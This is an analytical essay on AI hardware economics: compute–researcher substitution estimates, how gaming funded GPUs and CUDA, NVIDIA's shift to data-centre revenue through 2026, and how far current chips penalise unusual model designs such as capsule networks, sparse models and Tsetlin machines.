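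Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have too few experiments to work on. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) had assumed a value of exactly 1 in its main model.

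Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes. The other gave −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that companies need compute and researchers in fixed proportions.

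The estimates differ because the two versions measure research compute in different units. The one that gave 2.58 counts operations, while the one that gave −0.10 counts how many experiments the size of a frontier model the company could run. To see how the same history can produce opposite answers, suppose wages stay constant while operations become ten times cheaper, and both research compute per employee and the compute needed for a frontier model grow a hundredfold.

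| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an operation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Operations per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Price of a frontier-sized experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Frontier-sized experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

If compute is measured in operations, its price fell to a tenth and companies used a hundred times as much per researcher, so the elasticity is log 100 / log 10 = 2. If it is measured in experiments, the price of each experiment rose tenfold but the number per researcher stayed the same, so the elasticity is 0.

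Neither estimate is very reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. A different calculation gave 0.89, which would make compute and researchers weak complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still leaves a full account of compute's role in research to future work.

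Whether to count operations or frontier-sized experiments depends on how large useful experiments have to be. Operations are the better unit if researchers can keep learning from runs of the same size as frontier models grow, but not if experiments have to grow as fast as the models. Barnett's figures suggest something in between, with experiments growing more slowly than models. The compute behind the more compute-intensive innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about 5.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every five months. Some of the growth in experiments may only reflect what researchers could afford.

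## Did video games pay for AI's hardware, and who pays now?

Many of the experiments behind deep learning ran on chips designed for other customers. AlexNet was trained on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, a graphics card that cost $499 at launch in 2010 and that most buyers wanted for playing games. This is the basis for the argument that gamers subsidised AI by paying for years of work on parallel chips, which AI researchers then bought cheaply. If that is right, the date when deep learning became affordable depended partly on the market for games.

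### How gamers made parallel chips cheap

A chip company has to spend a lot on a design before it can sell anything, but each copy is fairly cheap to make. If the design costs F, each copy costs c and the company sells N of them, it breaks even at a price of

c + F/N

Hooker puts the cost of developing a chip at up to $80 million. Recovering that adds $8 to the price of each card if 10 million gamers buy one, but $80,000 if the only buyers are 1,000 research laboratories.

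Gamers and AI researchers paid the same price for gaming cards, and it was low because there were so many gamers. "Subsidy" is a loose word for this, because gamers didn't pay extra so that researchers could pay less. Scientists who bought NVIDIA's professional cards paid more. In 2010 the company sold versions of one chip in a gaming card for $499 and in a research card, the Tesla C2050, for about $2,500. The Tesla had memory that corrected its own errors, and it did 64-bit arithmetic about three times as fast. Many physics simulations needed those features, but neural networks didn't, so AI researchers could use the gaming card.

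Gamers had help paying for AI's hardware. The military, which wanted flight simulators, and film studios paid for much of the early work on computer graphics. NVIDIA has always relied on other companies to make its chips, and those companies improved their methods partly with money from phone and PC chips. Some of the revenue NVIDIA reported as gaming came from cryptocurrency miners. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined NVIDIA $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales in fiscal 2018.

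### From drawing pictures to running any program

Games need parallel chips because a screen has so many pixels. At 60 frames a second, a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs about 124 million pixel colours every second. The computer can work out most of them independently, using the same short calculation, so a chip with twice as many arithmetic circuits can draw nearly twice as fast.

The first 3D graphics cards for PCs could carry out only a fixed list of drawing steps. Game developers wanted to invent their own lighting and surface effects, and from 2001 NVIDIA's GeForce 3 let them write short programs for these effects. The next year ATI released the Radeon 9700 Pro, which Oh and Jung later used for their neural network. It ran these programs using floating-point arithmetic, which also benefits neural networks. Games needed it because rounding errors build up when several lighting effects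 are combined.

Until 2006, NVIDIA's chips used one set of circuits for the shapes in a scene and another for the colours of its pixels. One set was often idle while the other was busy, so the GeForce 8800 replaced both with 128 identical processors that could do either job. This made the chip much more like a general parallel computer.

Hooker calls the use of these chips for neural networks a "hardware fluke". That is fair for the chips, but NVIDIA invested deliberately in the software that made them easy to use. As a student at Stanford, Ian Buck had helped create Brook, a language for running ordinary calculations on graphics cards. NVIDIA hired him, announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. CUDA let programmers write for the cards in a version of C, a common programming language.

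CUDA also needed circuits that games could mostly do without. For example, programs had to be able to write a result anywhere in memory, and groups of threads needed a small, fast memory to share. NVIDIA put these circuits in its gaming cards as well as its research products, so a student who bought a GeForce to play games could also use it as a parallel computer.

### What CUDA cost before it had a market

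Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, hoped that scientists would use GPUs for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but few did at first. Understanding AI, quoting the journalist Steven Witt, reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. NVIDIA's share price had dropped by 70% by the end of 2008, and its board worried about a takeover attempt.

The share price is poor evidence of what CUDA cost. The financial crisis brought down most shares in 2008, and NVIDIA also had to pay for repairs to laptops with faulty graphics chips. Witt also quotes a podcast host, Ben Gilbert, as saying that NVIDIA was spending "many billions" on a small scientific market, which seems too high for CUDA alone. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration but not chip manufacturing, were $1.41 billion in the year to January 2012, according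 to its *CFO Commentary on Annual and Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2013 Results*. Six years at that rate would be $8.4 billion for the whole company. Gilbert was probably including the cost of designing the chips, which gamers were going to buy anyway.

CUDA's main costs to NVIDIA were the salaries of the programmers who developed it and the extra circuits on every chip. Nobody outside the company knows how much the circuits cost, but if they added $2 to each of 50 million chips a year, NVIDIA would have spent $100 million a year on something that most of its customers never used.

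The company could afford this because it also sold gaming cards. In the year to January 2013, its GPU division brought in $3.25 billion of its $4.28 billion revenue, and NVIDIA attributed the division's growth largely to those cards. Sales of its Tesla research products rose by 36.5%, helped by a large order for the Titan supercomputer. A few months after AlexNet won its contest, NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2013), its annual report to US regulators, described it as "a visual computing company" and gave virus simulation, weather forecasting and oil exploration as examples of how supercomputers used its chips.

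Gaming helped AI by spreading the cost of designing parallel chips over millions of buyers and by funding CUDA for years while few people wanted it. A company that sold only research chips would probably have given up or run out of money.

### The neural-network machines of the 1980s and 1990s

Companies and laboratories that built parallel machines without a mass market mostly ran out of money. In 1985, the Massachusetts company Thinking Machines introduced the Connection Machine, which could have up to 65,536 simple processors. The company's early funding came from the Pentagon's research agency, and it went bankrupt after that funding ended. Reprogrammable chips overtook Bell Labs' ANNA chip within two years. Hooker thinks such efforts failed because there were too few users to pay for repeated attempts at custom chips.

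She also writes that most of the machines people built, including the Ring Array Processor of 1989, were designed for logic programming and suited neural networks badly. She is mistaken about the Ring Array Processor, which Nelson Morgan and colleagues in Berkeley built to train neural networks for speech recognition. They used ordinary signal-processing chips, so they too relied on a market that other people had paid for. The correction makes the lack of a market look more important, since at least one group had a machine that suited the idea and it still didn't spread.

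Fast progress in ordinary processors made the problem worse. Suppose engineers start designing a special chip ten times as fast as current ordinary chips, and ordinary chips double in speed every two years. Ordinary chips will catch up in 6.6 years. If the design takes three years, the special chip will be only 3.5 times as fast as ordinary chips when it goes on sale, and they will catch up 3.6 years later. The company then needs a successor, which it can afford only if the first chip has sold well. Gamers bought new cards often enough for NVIDIA to keep releasing faster designs.

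Improvements in ordinary processors slowed in the mid-2000s. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionately less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. When that was no longer true, clock speeds levelled off. If ordinary chips had doubled in speed only every five years, the same tenfold lead would have lasted almost 17 years. A company launching a neural-network chip in 2005 would therefore have had a much better chance than one launching in 1990, even without gamers. This slowdown may deserve some of the credit that people give to gaming.

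### What if nobody had played games?

AI researchers would still have had ordinary processors, which were also becoming more parallel. Intel's Core i7-2600K, a desktop processor from 2011, could do 64 calculations per clock cycle, for a peak of about 218 billion FLOP/s. But games had some influence on ordinary processors too, since Intel had added some of its parallel circuits in the 1990s to handle video and 3D graphics.

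Scientific computing might have paid for separate parallel chips, but only on a small scale. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $339 million in the year to January 2016, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. At the company's average profit margin, about $190 million of that remained after manufacturing costs. By Hooker's figures, this would have paid for a new chip every few years, although NVIDIA was spending over a billion dollars a year on its whole business. Some of the $339 million came from AI, so science alone would have supported less.

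Gamers also paid for game consoles, which are sometimes proposed as a substitute source of computing power. Some researchers did use consoles, and in 2010 the US Air Force linked over 1,700 PlayStation 3s into a supercomputer. But Sony initially sold the PlayStation 3 for less than it cost to make and expected to earn the money back from games. It had little reason to help people who bought consoles but no games, and in 2010 a software update removed the option of installing another operating system.

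The best evidence that AI could have advanced without gaming is Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, a chip designed for neural networks. Google started the project in 2013 after calculating that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Within 15 months, it had designed the chip and had it working in its data centres. The first TPU could only run trained networks, but a 2017 version could also train them. A rich company could clearly get such a chip quickly, but Google wanted one because neural networks had become good at recognising speech, and Hinton's group had used gaming cards for some of the work that showed this.

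The length of the delay without gaming depends on how much better value GPUs were than the alternatives, and on how fast the alternatives were improving:

delay in years = log(GPU's advantage) / log(1 + yearly improvement)

The GTX 580, a GPU, cost $499 and could do at most 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. The Core i7-2600K, a CPU, cost $317 and could do at most 218 billion. The GPU offered about 4.6 times as much peak computing power per dollar. Its price also included memory, so the gap between the chips alone was somewhat larger.

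The table compares this with three other measurements. The lowest comes from Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel, who reported in 2010 that a GTX 280 was on average 2.5 times as fast as a quad-core Intel processor when both ran well-tuned programs. Intel had an interest in a low number. The other two come from Raina and colleagues, whose processor ran unusually slowly on the largest network. None of the three accounts for price. For yearly improvement, the table uses the rates implied by MIT FutureTech's figures, which are 51% for 1946 to 2012 and, if both machines use 64-bit numbers, 16% since 2012.

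| Measurement | GPU's advantage | Delay at 51% a year | Delay at 16% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's tests of tuned programs | 2.5 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Peak speed per dollar in 2011 | 4.6 | 4 years | 10 years |
| Raina's network with small patches | 10 | 6 years | 16 years |
| Raina's largest network | 73 | 10 years | 29 years |

The longest delays are unlikely, because people could have spent more on hardware. AlexNet's two cards had the same peak speed as about 15 of the Intel processors, which would have cost about $4,800, not counting the rest of the computers. A university department could have afforded that, though sending data between machines would have slowed training somewhat. Companies such as Google were already training large networks on processors. They could have continued, then built their own chips once the results were good enough.

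A reasonable guess is that without gaming, deep learning would have taken off two to eight years later, though the delay could have been almost nothing or more than ten years. Much depends on whether somebody with money would have believed in neural networks, since fewer students could have paid to test them themselves. The delay needn't have been permanent, because Google's experience suggests that companies would have quickly developed special chips once neural networks were making money.

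### How AI became NVIDIA's main customer

NVIDIA's accounts show when AI took over from gaming. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so the year to January 2017 covers most of 2016.

| Period | Total revenue | Gaming | Data centres | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2013 | $4.28 billion | – | – | – |
| Year to January 2016 | $5.01 billion | $2.82 billion | $0.34 billion | 7% |
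| Year to January 2017 | $6.91 billion | $4.06 billion | $0.83 billion | 12% |
| Year to January 2021 | $16.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $6.7 billion | 40% |
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion | 78% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion | 90% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | – | $89.0 billion | 93% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | – | $107.6 billion | 93% |

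NVIDIA didn't publish separate figures for gaming and data centres in its 2013 accounts. By 2017 the company was telling shareholders in its annual report that AI had "fueled the rapid growth" of its data-centre business. The figures for the year to January 2021 come from DV Hardware's *NVIDIA quarterly revenue smashes through $5 billion for first time* (2021). Some of that year's growth came from NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, and had little to do with chips, as GfxSpeak points out.

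Gaming was therefore still the larger business in 2020, eight years after AlexNet. The transformer and GPT-3 both appeared while gamers were NVIDIA's biggest group of customers. This changed with the demand for language models. NVIDIA's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reported that data-centre revenue had risen by 217% in a year, and that large cloud companies accounted for more than half of it in the final quarter. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026) takes the figures for the year to January 2026 from the company's annual filing.

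The table has no gaming figures for the latest quarters because NVIDIA stopped publishing them. The last figure it published was $3.7 billion, for the quarter to January 2026 (Law, 2026, *NVIDIA Parks PC And Console Gaming Under "Edge Computing"*). Since then the company has combined games with workstations, robots, cars and some other products in a category called Edge Computing. That whole category brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, while data centres brought in 13 times as much.

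Gaming hasn't shrunk, though. Its revenue grew almost sixfold between the years to January 2016 and January 2026, but data-centre revenue grew about 570-fold.

### More spending or better chips?

The computing power NVIDIA sells each year is its revenue multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Its data-centre revenue rose by about 89% a year over those ten years. MIT FutureTech's figures imply that computing power per dollar rose by about 40% a year after 2012, or 29-fold in ten years. At those rates, the computing power NVIDIA sold each year would have grown 16,500-fold.

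On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that increase comes from spending and a third from efficiency. Without the gains from low-precision numbers, efficiency improved by an estimated 16% a year, and spending accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. These figures are rough because data-centre revenue includes network equipment and the efficiency estimates compare only two machines.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier, and four quarters at that level would total $430 billion. If annual revenue kept growing by 110% a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in under eight years. Once spending growth slows, growth in computing power would have to come mostly from better chips.

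Some of the spending also goes to profit. NVIDIA's gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying to make its products) rose from 52% in the year to January 2013 to 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At the earlier margin, hardware with the same manufacturing cost would sell for about half the price. For buyers, that would equal about two years of improvement at 40% a year.

But those profits also pay for faster development. NVIDIA's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, the company spends as much in 16 days as it did in the whole year to January 2013, without adjusting for inflation. AI demand can therefore speed up hardware progress in a way that gaming could not, because it provides much more money for development.

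### What happens if AI revenue falls?

That money could also disappear. In the year to January 2017, NVIDIA could have lost all its data-centre customers and still made about $3.6 billion in gross profit at its average margin, nearly twice its operating expenses. In the October 2026 quarter, its operating expenses were larger than all the revenue from Edge Computing, its business outside data centres. Without data-centre sales, it could not have covered those expenses even if its other products had cost nothing to make, so it would have to cut research on new chips severely.

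If AI spending fell, companies would still have the chips they had already bought. They might rent them out cheaply to cover their costs, so researchers could have more computing power for a few years even as the development of new chips slowed. How long that lasted would depend on how soon the old chips wore out or became too expensive to run.

Other businesses still pay for some of AI's hardware. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, which are public cloud companies and the largest consumer internet companies. Many of them earn most of their money from advertising, shopping or ordinary software, and can spend it on AI chips before AI earns enough to cover the expense. But they buy the chips for AI and will stop if they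 no longer expect it to be profitable, whereas gamers would have kept buying graphics cards whatever happened to neural networks.

NVIDIA has taken on some of the same risk. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA could owe up to $118 billion under guarantees, including $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. It has also promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, with $203 billion due in its next fiscal year. If AI revenue fell short, the company could lose sales and still have to pay for parts it no longer needed.

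### Memory shortages and the price of gaming cards

In late 2026 the immediate problem is supply. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that customers wanted more than the company could deliver. NVIDIA's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and then to $390 billion. It attributed the latest increase mainly to agreements to buy memory over several years. NVIDIA has also signed new suppliers for substrates, which connect a chip to its circuit board, and for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit. It may pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand faster. In its forecasts, the company assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

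Memory limits the speed of many AI programs, and it is becoming more expensive. S&P Global (2026) reports that NVIDIA warned in the summer that memory costs would reduce its margins. The company now expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, because it is honouring prices it agreed earlier, and it plans to revise its prices after that. Computing power per dollar could therefore stop improving for a while even as chips get faster.

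Gamers are probably paying more for the same reason. AI processors and gaming cards use different types of memory, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of both and can shift factory capacity between them. NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at an official price of $1,999. In May 2026 it was selling for over $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. The article doesn't explain the increase, and memory may not be the only cause, because some people buy this card to run AI models at home. NVIDIA no longer reports gaming separately, but S&P Global puts its gross margin on gaming at 58% in the quarter to July, higher than analysts expected. That would suggest that NVIDIA has passed much of the extra cost on to buyers.

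This also makes it hard to tell whether AI demand has left gamers with fewer cards. Edge Computing revenue in the October quarter was 42% higher than a year earlier, but a 50% rise in every price in that category would have produced about the same increase even if NVIDIA had sold 5% fewer products.

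## How heavily do today's chips penalise unusual ideas?

Most of NVIDIA's revenue now comes from customers who run large neural networks, so its engineers have good reason to design chips for the calculations those networks already use. Critics worry that this creates a loop in which better chips make current models cheaper, which attracts more researchers to them, and chipmakers then tune the next chips for those models. An idea that needs a different kind of calculation would fall further behind each time, even if it is good.

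Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that "no one uses a different hardware paradigm because it's not supported", and that nobody supports it because nobody uses it. They also give the opposing case, that if everyone works on one kind of chip, improvements accumulate faster and competing ideas get similar tools. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) points out that timing makes the problem worse, because AI methods change within weeks or months, much faster than anyone can develop a chip.

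How much the hardware lottery matters depends on the size of the penalty. A good idea could survive running 20% slower than its rivals, but probably not a hundred times slower.

### Why users leave ordinary processors

The loop used to be weaker because nearly everyone used the same processors. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, explain that sales of ordinary processors funded better ones, which attracted more buyers. When progress slowed, people replaced their computers less often and the largest users moved to specialised chips, which left less money for improving the ordinary ones.

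They also estimated how many chips a user must need before a specialised design is worth its development cost. That number depends on how fast ordinary processors improve, which determines how long the specialised chip keeps its lead.

| Specialised chip's initial advantage | Chips needed if ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
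| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The 48% figure is for the best years of Moore's law, and the 8% figure is for 2008 to 2013. The slowdown made specialised chips attractive to many more users, but 15,000 chips is still far more than a research group needs. Thompson and Spanuth therefore expect scientists who run rare calculations, and anyone whose calculations change quickly, to stay in a "slow lane" of ordinary processors. Cloud companies could help some of them by paying for specialised chips and renting them out.

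The gap between ordinary processors and AI hardware could grow quickly. At 8% a year, ordinary processors become about twice as good in ten years, while AI hardware becomes 29 times as good by MIT FutureTech's figures. An idea that could run only on ordinary processors would therefore end up 13 times as expensive to run as a rival on AI hardware that started at the same cost. Few ideas face that full penalty, because GPUs can run a wide range of programs, though they run some much better than others.

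### Capsule networks on GPUs and TPUs

The capsule network is Hooker's main modern example of an idea that suits today's chips badly. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known version in 2017. They wanted a network that would keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, which ordinary convolutional networks do poorly. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents how likely a part is to be present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's tilt.

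Since a probability can't exceed 1, the network shrinks each vector s with a "squashing" function:

squash(s) = |s|² / (1 + |s|²) · s/|s|

Squashing shrinks a vector of length 0.5 to 0.2, and one of length 10 to 0.99. The other unusual operation is routing by agreement. Each low-level capsule, which might represent a nose, predicts the vector of each higher-level one, such as a face. For each higher-level capsule, the computer takes a weighted average of the predictions, squashes it and checks how well each prediction matches the result. Predictions that match get more weight in the next round.

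Routing involves a lot of data and little arithmetic. In the 2017 network for reading digits, 1,152 low-level capsules each predicted 16 numbers for each of ten digits, a total of 184,320 numbers per image. Each full round of routing reads these numbers once to average them and once to compare them, doing about two operations per number each time. For 32-bit numbers, that is half an operation per byte, so the chip's memory speed limits routing unless a special kernel keeps the numbers in fast storage.

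In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard describe trying to run a convolutional version of the design at Google. It ran reasonably well on CPUs, but GPUs and TPUs had fast kernels for only a small set of standard operations. The best workaround was to build the capsules out of those operations, which required copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary. They also tried tools that generate new kernels automatically. After an hour's search, a generated kernel for an ordinary convolution was still eight times too slow. In another test, a tool took only about 17 minutes to find a kernel faster than hand-tuned code, but a whole program may need many kernels.

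Barham and Isard blame the software as well as the chips, because programmers had put their effort into a few large, inflexible kernels. Some of the penalty was avoidable. A year earlier, in a Princeton project described in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) made capsule training 2.2 times as fast by using a compiler that generates custom kernels.

Slow chips were clearly not the only thing holding capsule networks back, since the early results also gave researchers a reason to lose interest. On the small colour pictures that Krizhevsky had used in 2009, Sabour and her coauthors got 10.6% wrong by combining seven capsule networks, while the best ordinary networks of 2017 got less than 4% wrong. Those ordinary networks had been tuned for years, so the comparison doesn't settle which idea was better.

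### Moving software from one chip to another

Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) looked for a broader measure in *The Grand Illusion*. They took about 65 functions from each of three popular AI software libraries, including the 20 most used and a random sample from every level of popularity. They then ran the libraries' own tests on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed some or all of their tests.

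| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better, as 46% of the most used PyTorch functions failed on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Convolution took only about 1.5 times as long, but a sorting function took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, or about 6,000 times as long. Using the TPU would therefore have slowed a researcher whose idea relied on sorting far more than one who used convolution.

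JAX's results show that the TPU itself was not the main problem. On the same chip, 97% of JAX's functions passed, and 92% of those timed ran faster than on the GPU. Google had built JAX around its own compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, whereas PyTorch's support for TPUs came in a separate add-on. Improving the software is much cheaper than developing a new chip.

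The slowdowns probably overstate what a researcher would see in a long training run. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, in which moving data and recompiling code for new input sizes can take most of the time. They also used software from 2022 and 2023. But the problem remained in December 2025, when Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs.

### Sparse and spiking networks

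In 2020 Hooker gave pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero, as an example of a successful technique that chips handled badly. She predicted that the next few generations of chips or kernels would fix this, and NVIDIA has partly fixed it. Its recent AI chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern of two in every four weights, which at most doubles their speed. That is far less than the 20-fold saving in arithmetic from removing 95% of the weights in an irregular pattern.

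Special kernels help more. In 2020 Trevor Gale and colleagues wrote some for irregular sparsity that reached 27% of the V100's peak speed for 32-bit numbers. But the V100 can multiply dense matrices of 16-bit numbers about eight times as fast, so the kernels reached only around 3.4% of its dense peak. At that rate, the 95% sparse network would do 95% less arithmetic but take about 1.5 times as long as a dense one running at full speed, or three-quarters as long as a dense one running at half speed.

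Spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, have a similar problem. Suppose 10% of the neurons fire in each time step, and the network takes four steps to produce an answer. A chip that calculates only when a pulse arrives would average 0.4 additions per weight. A GPU running each step as an ordinary matrix multiplication would do four multiplications and four additions per weight, which is four times the work of a normal network.

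That hasn't stopped people from training good spiking networks on GPUs. In 2024 Man Yao and colleagues adapted the training to suit the GPU by using small whole numbers, then converted the numbers to pulses when running the trained networks. One network with 19 million parameters classified about 80% of ImageNet pictures correctly, roughly matching an ordinary vision transformer of similar size from 2020.

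### A Tsetlin machine on an H100

A recent measurement concerns the Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules instead of weights. A rule joins several conditions with AND, for example "the text contains *vacuum* and does not contain *carpet*". The machine keeps a counter, typically from 0 to 255, for every possible condition in a rule. Training moves the counters up or down, and the rule includes a condition only while its counter is above a threshold.

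*FastOmniTMAE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used Tsetlin machines to represent words as lists of numbers and timed the same training job on several kinds of hardware.

| Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|
| Core i9 desktop processor, one thread | 58 seconds |
| H100 server's ordinary processor, one thread | 87 seconds |
| ZCU104 board, using circuits that engineers can rewire | 120 seconds |
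| H100 GPU | 493 seconds |

The H100 took more than five times as long as a single thread on the ordinary processor beside it. Kadhim and colleagues say this is because the method's rules need simple logical operations, while the H100 devotes much of its circuitry to multiplying and adding.

The mismatch is real, but it can't explain most of the delay. With 32 rules and 80,000 possible conditions, each machine has 2.56 million one-byte counters. If the H100 read and rewrote every counter for each of the 352,000 training examples, moving the data would take about half a second at full bandwidth. Even twenty simple integer operations per counter would add only a little over a second. The actual run took about 300 times as long as these two times combined, so the program probably left nearly all of the chip idle.

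Earlier work also suggests this. In 2021 a group that included Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who invented the Tsetlin machine and co-wrote the 2026 paper, reported that a version redesigned for parallel hardware learned up to 50 times faster. On a V100, training took almost as long with 20 rules as with 7,000. If the newer machine behaves similarly, 32 rules are far too few to use an H100 fully.

The method was nearly as accurate as Word2Vec and FastText, two simple neural methods from the 2010s. Its similarity scores for pairs of words had an average correlation of 0.537 with human judgments, compared with 0.542 for Word2Vec and 0.550 for FastText. This gives little indication of how a Tsetlin machine would compare with a modern language model on any chip.

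### Are text diffusion models a victim of the hardware?

Yazdanbakhsh suggests, without giving measurements, that chips designed for transformers could sideline text diffusion, which might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. A text diffusion model typically starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time. Most of these models are themselves transformers that produce words in a different order, so GPUs run them fairly well.

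In some conditions, GPUs suit diffusion language models better than ordinary ones. Suppose a diffusion model writes 256 tokens in 64 rounds. It fetches its weights from memory once per round, or 64 times, while an ordinary transformer fetches them once per token, or 256 times. The diffusion model does 64 times as much arithmetic because each round covers every position, but with only one user, the GPU's arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle. It could therefore finish up to four times as fast. With hundreds of users at once, the ordinary transformer also uses each weight many times per fetch, so the circuits are no longer idle and the extra arithmetic slows the diffusion model down.

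Outside testing supports the claim of speed. Inception, which makes the Mercury diffusion models, reported in 2025 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured 1,109 tokens per second from its smaller coding model on H100s. Diffusion models have a larger disadvantage in training. Shen Nie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a common type of text diffusion model needed about 16 times as much compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. Training both types involves nearly the same matrix multiplications, so the chip can't be responsible for the difference.

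### Chips built for one kind of model

A few companies have designed chips that give up most of the GPU's flexibility. Etched, a Californian start-up, announced a chip called Sohu in 2024 that would run only transformers. Etched claimed that eight Sohu chips could process over 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 23,000 for eight H100s. Customers didn't yet have the chip, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

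Each token takes about 140 billion FLOP, so to meet the claim every Sohu would have to sustain 8.8 quadrillion FLOP/s, over four times the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. By the same calculation, the H100s in the comparison were running at only a fifth of their peak. Even if Sohu always ran at its full peak, that peak would have to be about 4.4 times the H100's, and the rest of its 22-fold advantage would come from utilisation five times as high. Better software could close some of that gap in utilisation.

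Taalas, a Canadian company, went further in February 2026 with a chip that has the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. It claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. That is physically plausible because the chip doesn't need to fetch the weights from memory. An H100 generating one token at a time has to fetch all 8 billion of them for each token, which takes 2.4 milliseconds at 8 bits per weight and limits it to about 420 tokens per second. Taalas also put a demonstration online so people could see the speed. But it stored many of the weights in 3 bits each and acknowledged that this made the answers somewhat worse.

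Neither chip can train a model, so researchers can still try other designs on GPUs. The lock-in would come later, when a company decides what to offer its customers. If a fixed chip made the old design ten times cheaper to run, a new design on GPUs would have to be much better to be worth the price. Taalas says it can put a new model on a chip in two months, which would reduce the problem for new models similar to the old ones.

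### What a fair test would hold equal

None of these cases shows that a better idea lost to the transformer because of hardware, though some people are convinced this has happened. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice, and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol points out that different parts of the brain's cortex have different structures, while AI researchers use much the same design for text, images and sound.

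The scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against the strongest version of this view. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs by the number of operations each needed, not the time each took, so GPUs' greater speed on parallel work can't directly explain the transformer's lead. It may explain part of the lead indirectly, through the extra effort researchers have put into tuning transformers.

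To separate an idea's merit from its fit with the chip, researchers can compare a new method B with an established method A at the same quality of result:

cost of B / cost of A = (operations B needs / operations A needs) × (A's speed / B's speed)

Speed here means operations per second on equally expensive hardware. Only the second factor is a penalty from the hardware and software. If B needs half as many operations as A but runs at a tenth of the speed, it costs five times as much, although it would cost half as much on a chip that suited both. B would then clearly have lost the hardware lottery. The pruned network comes close, because it needs a twentieth as many operations but runs at a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the speed. Text diffusion doesn't qualify in training, because it needs about 16 times as many operations.

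A slow run alone gives only the second factor. If good and bad unusual ideas are equally likely to run slowly, slowness is not evidence for or against an idea.

The first factor is hard to measure fairly, because both methods need the same training data, equally careful tuning and tests at several sizes. The second factor depends on the programmers. FlashAttention made attention almost six times as fast on the same chip, so a sixfold difference between two methods may only mean that one had better kernels.

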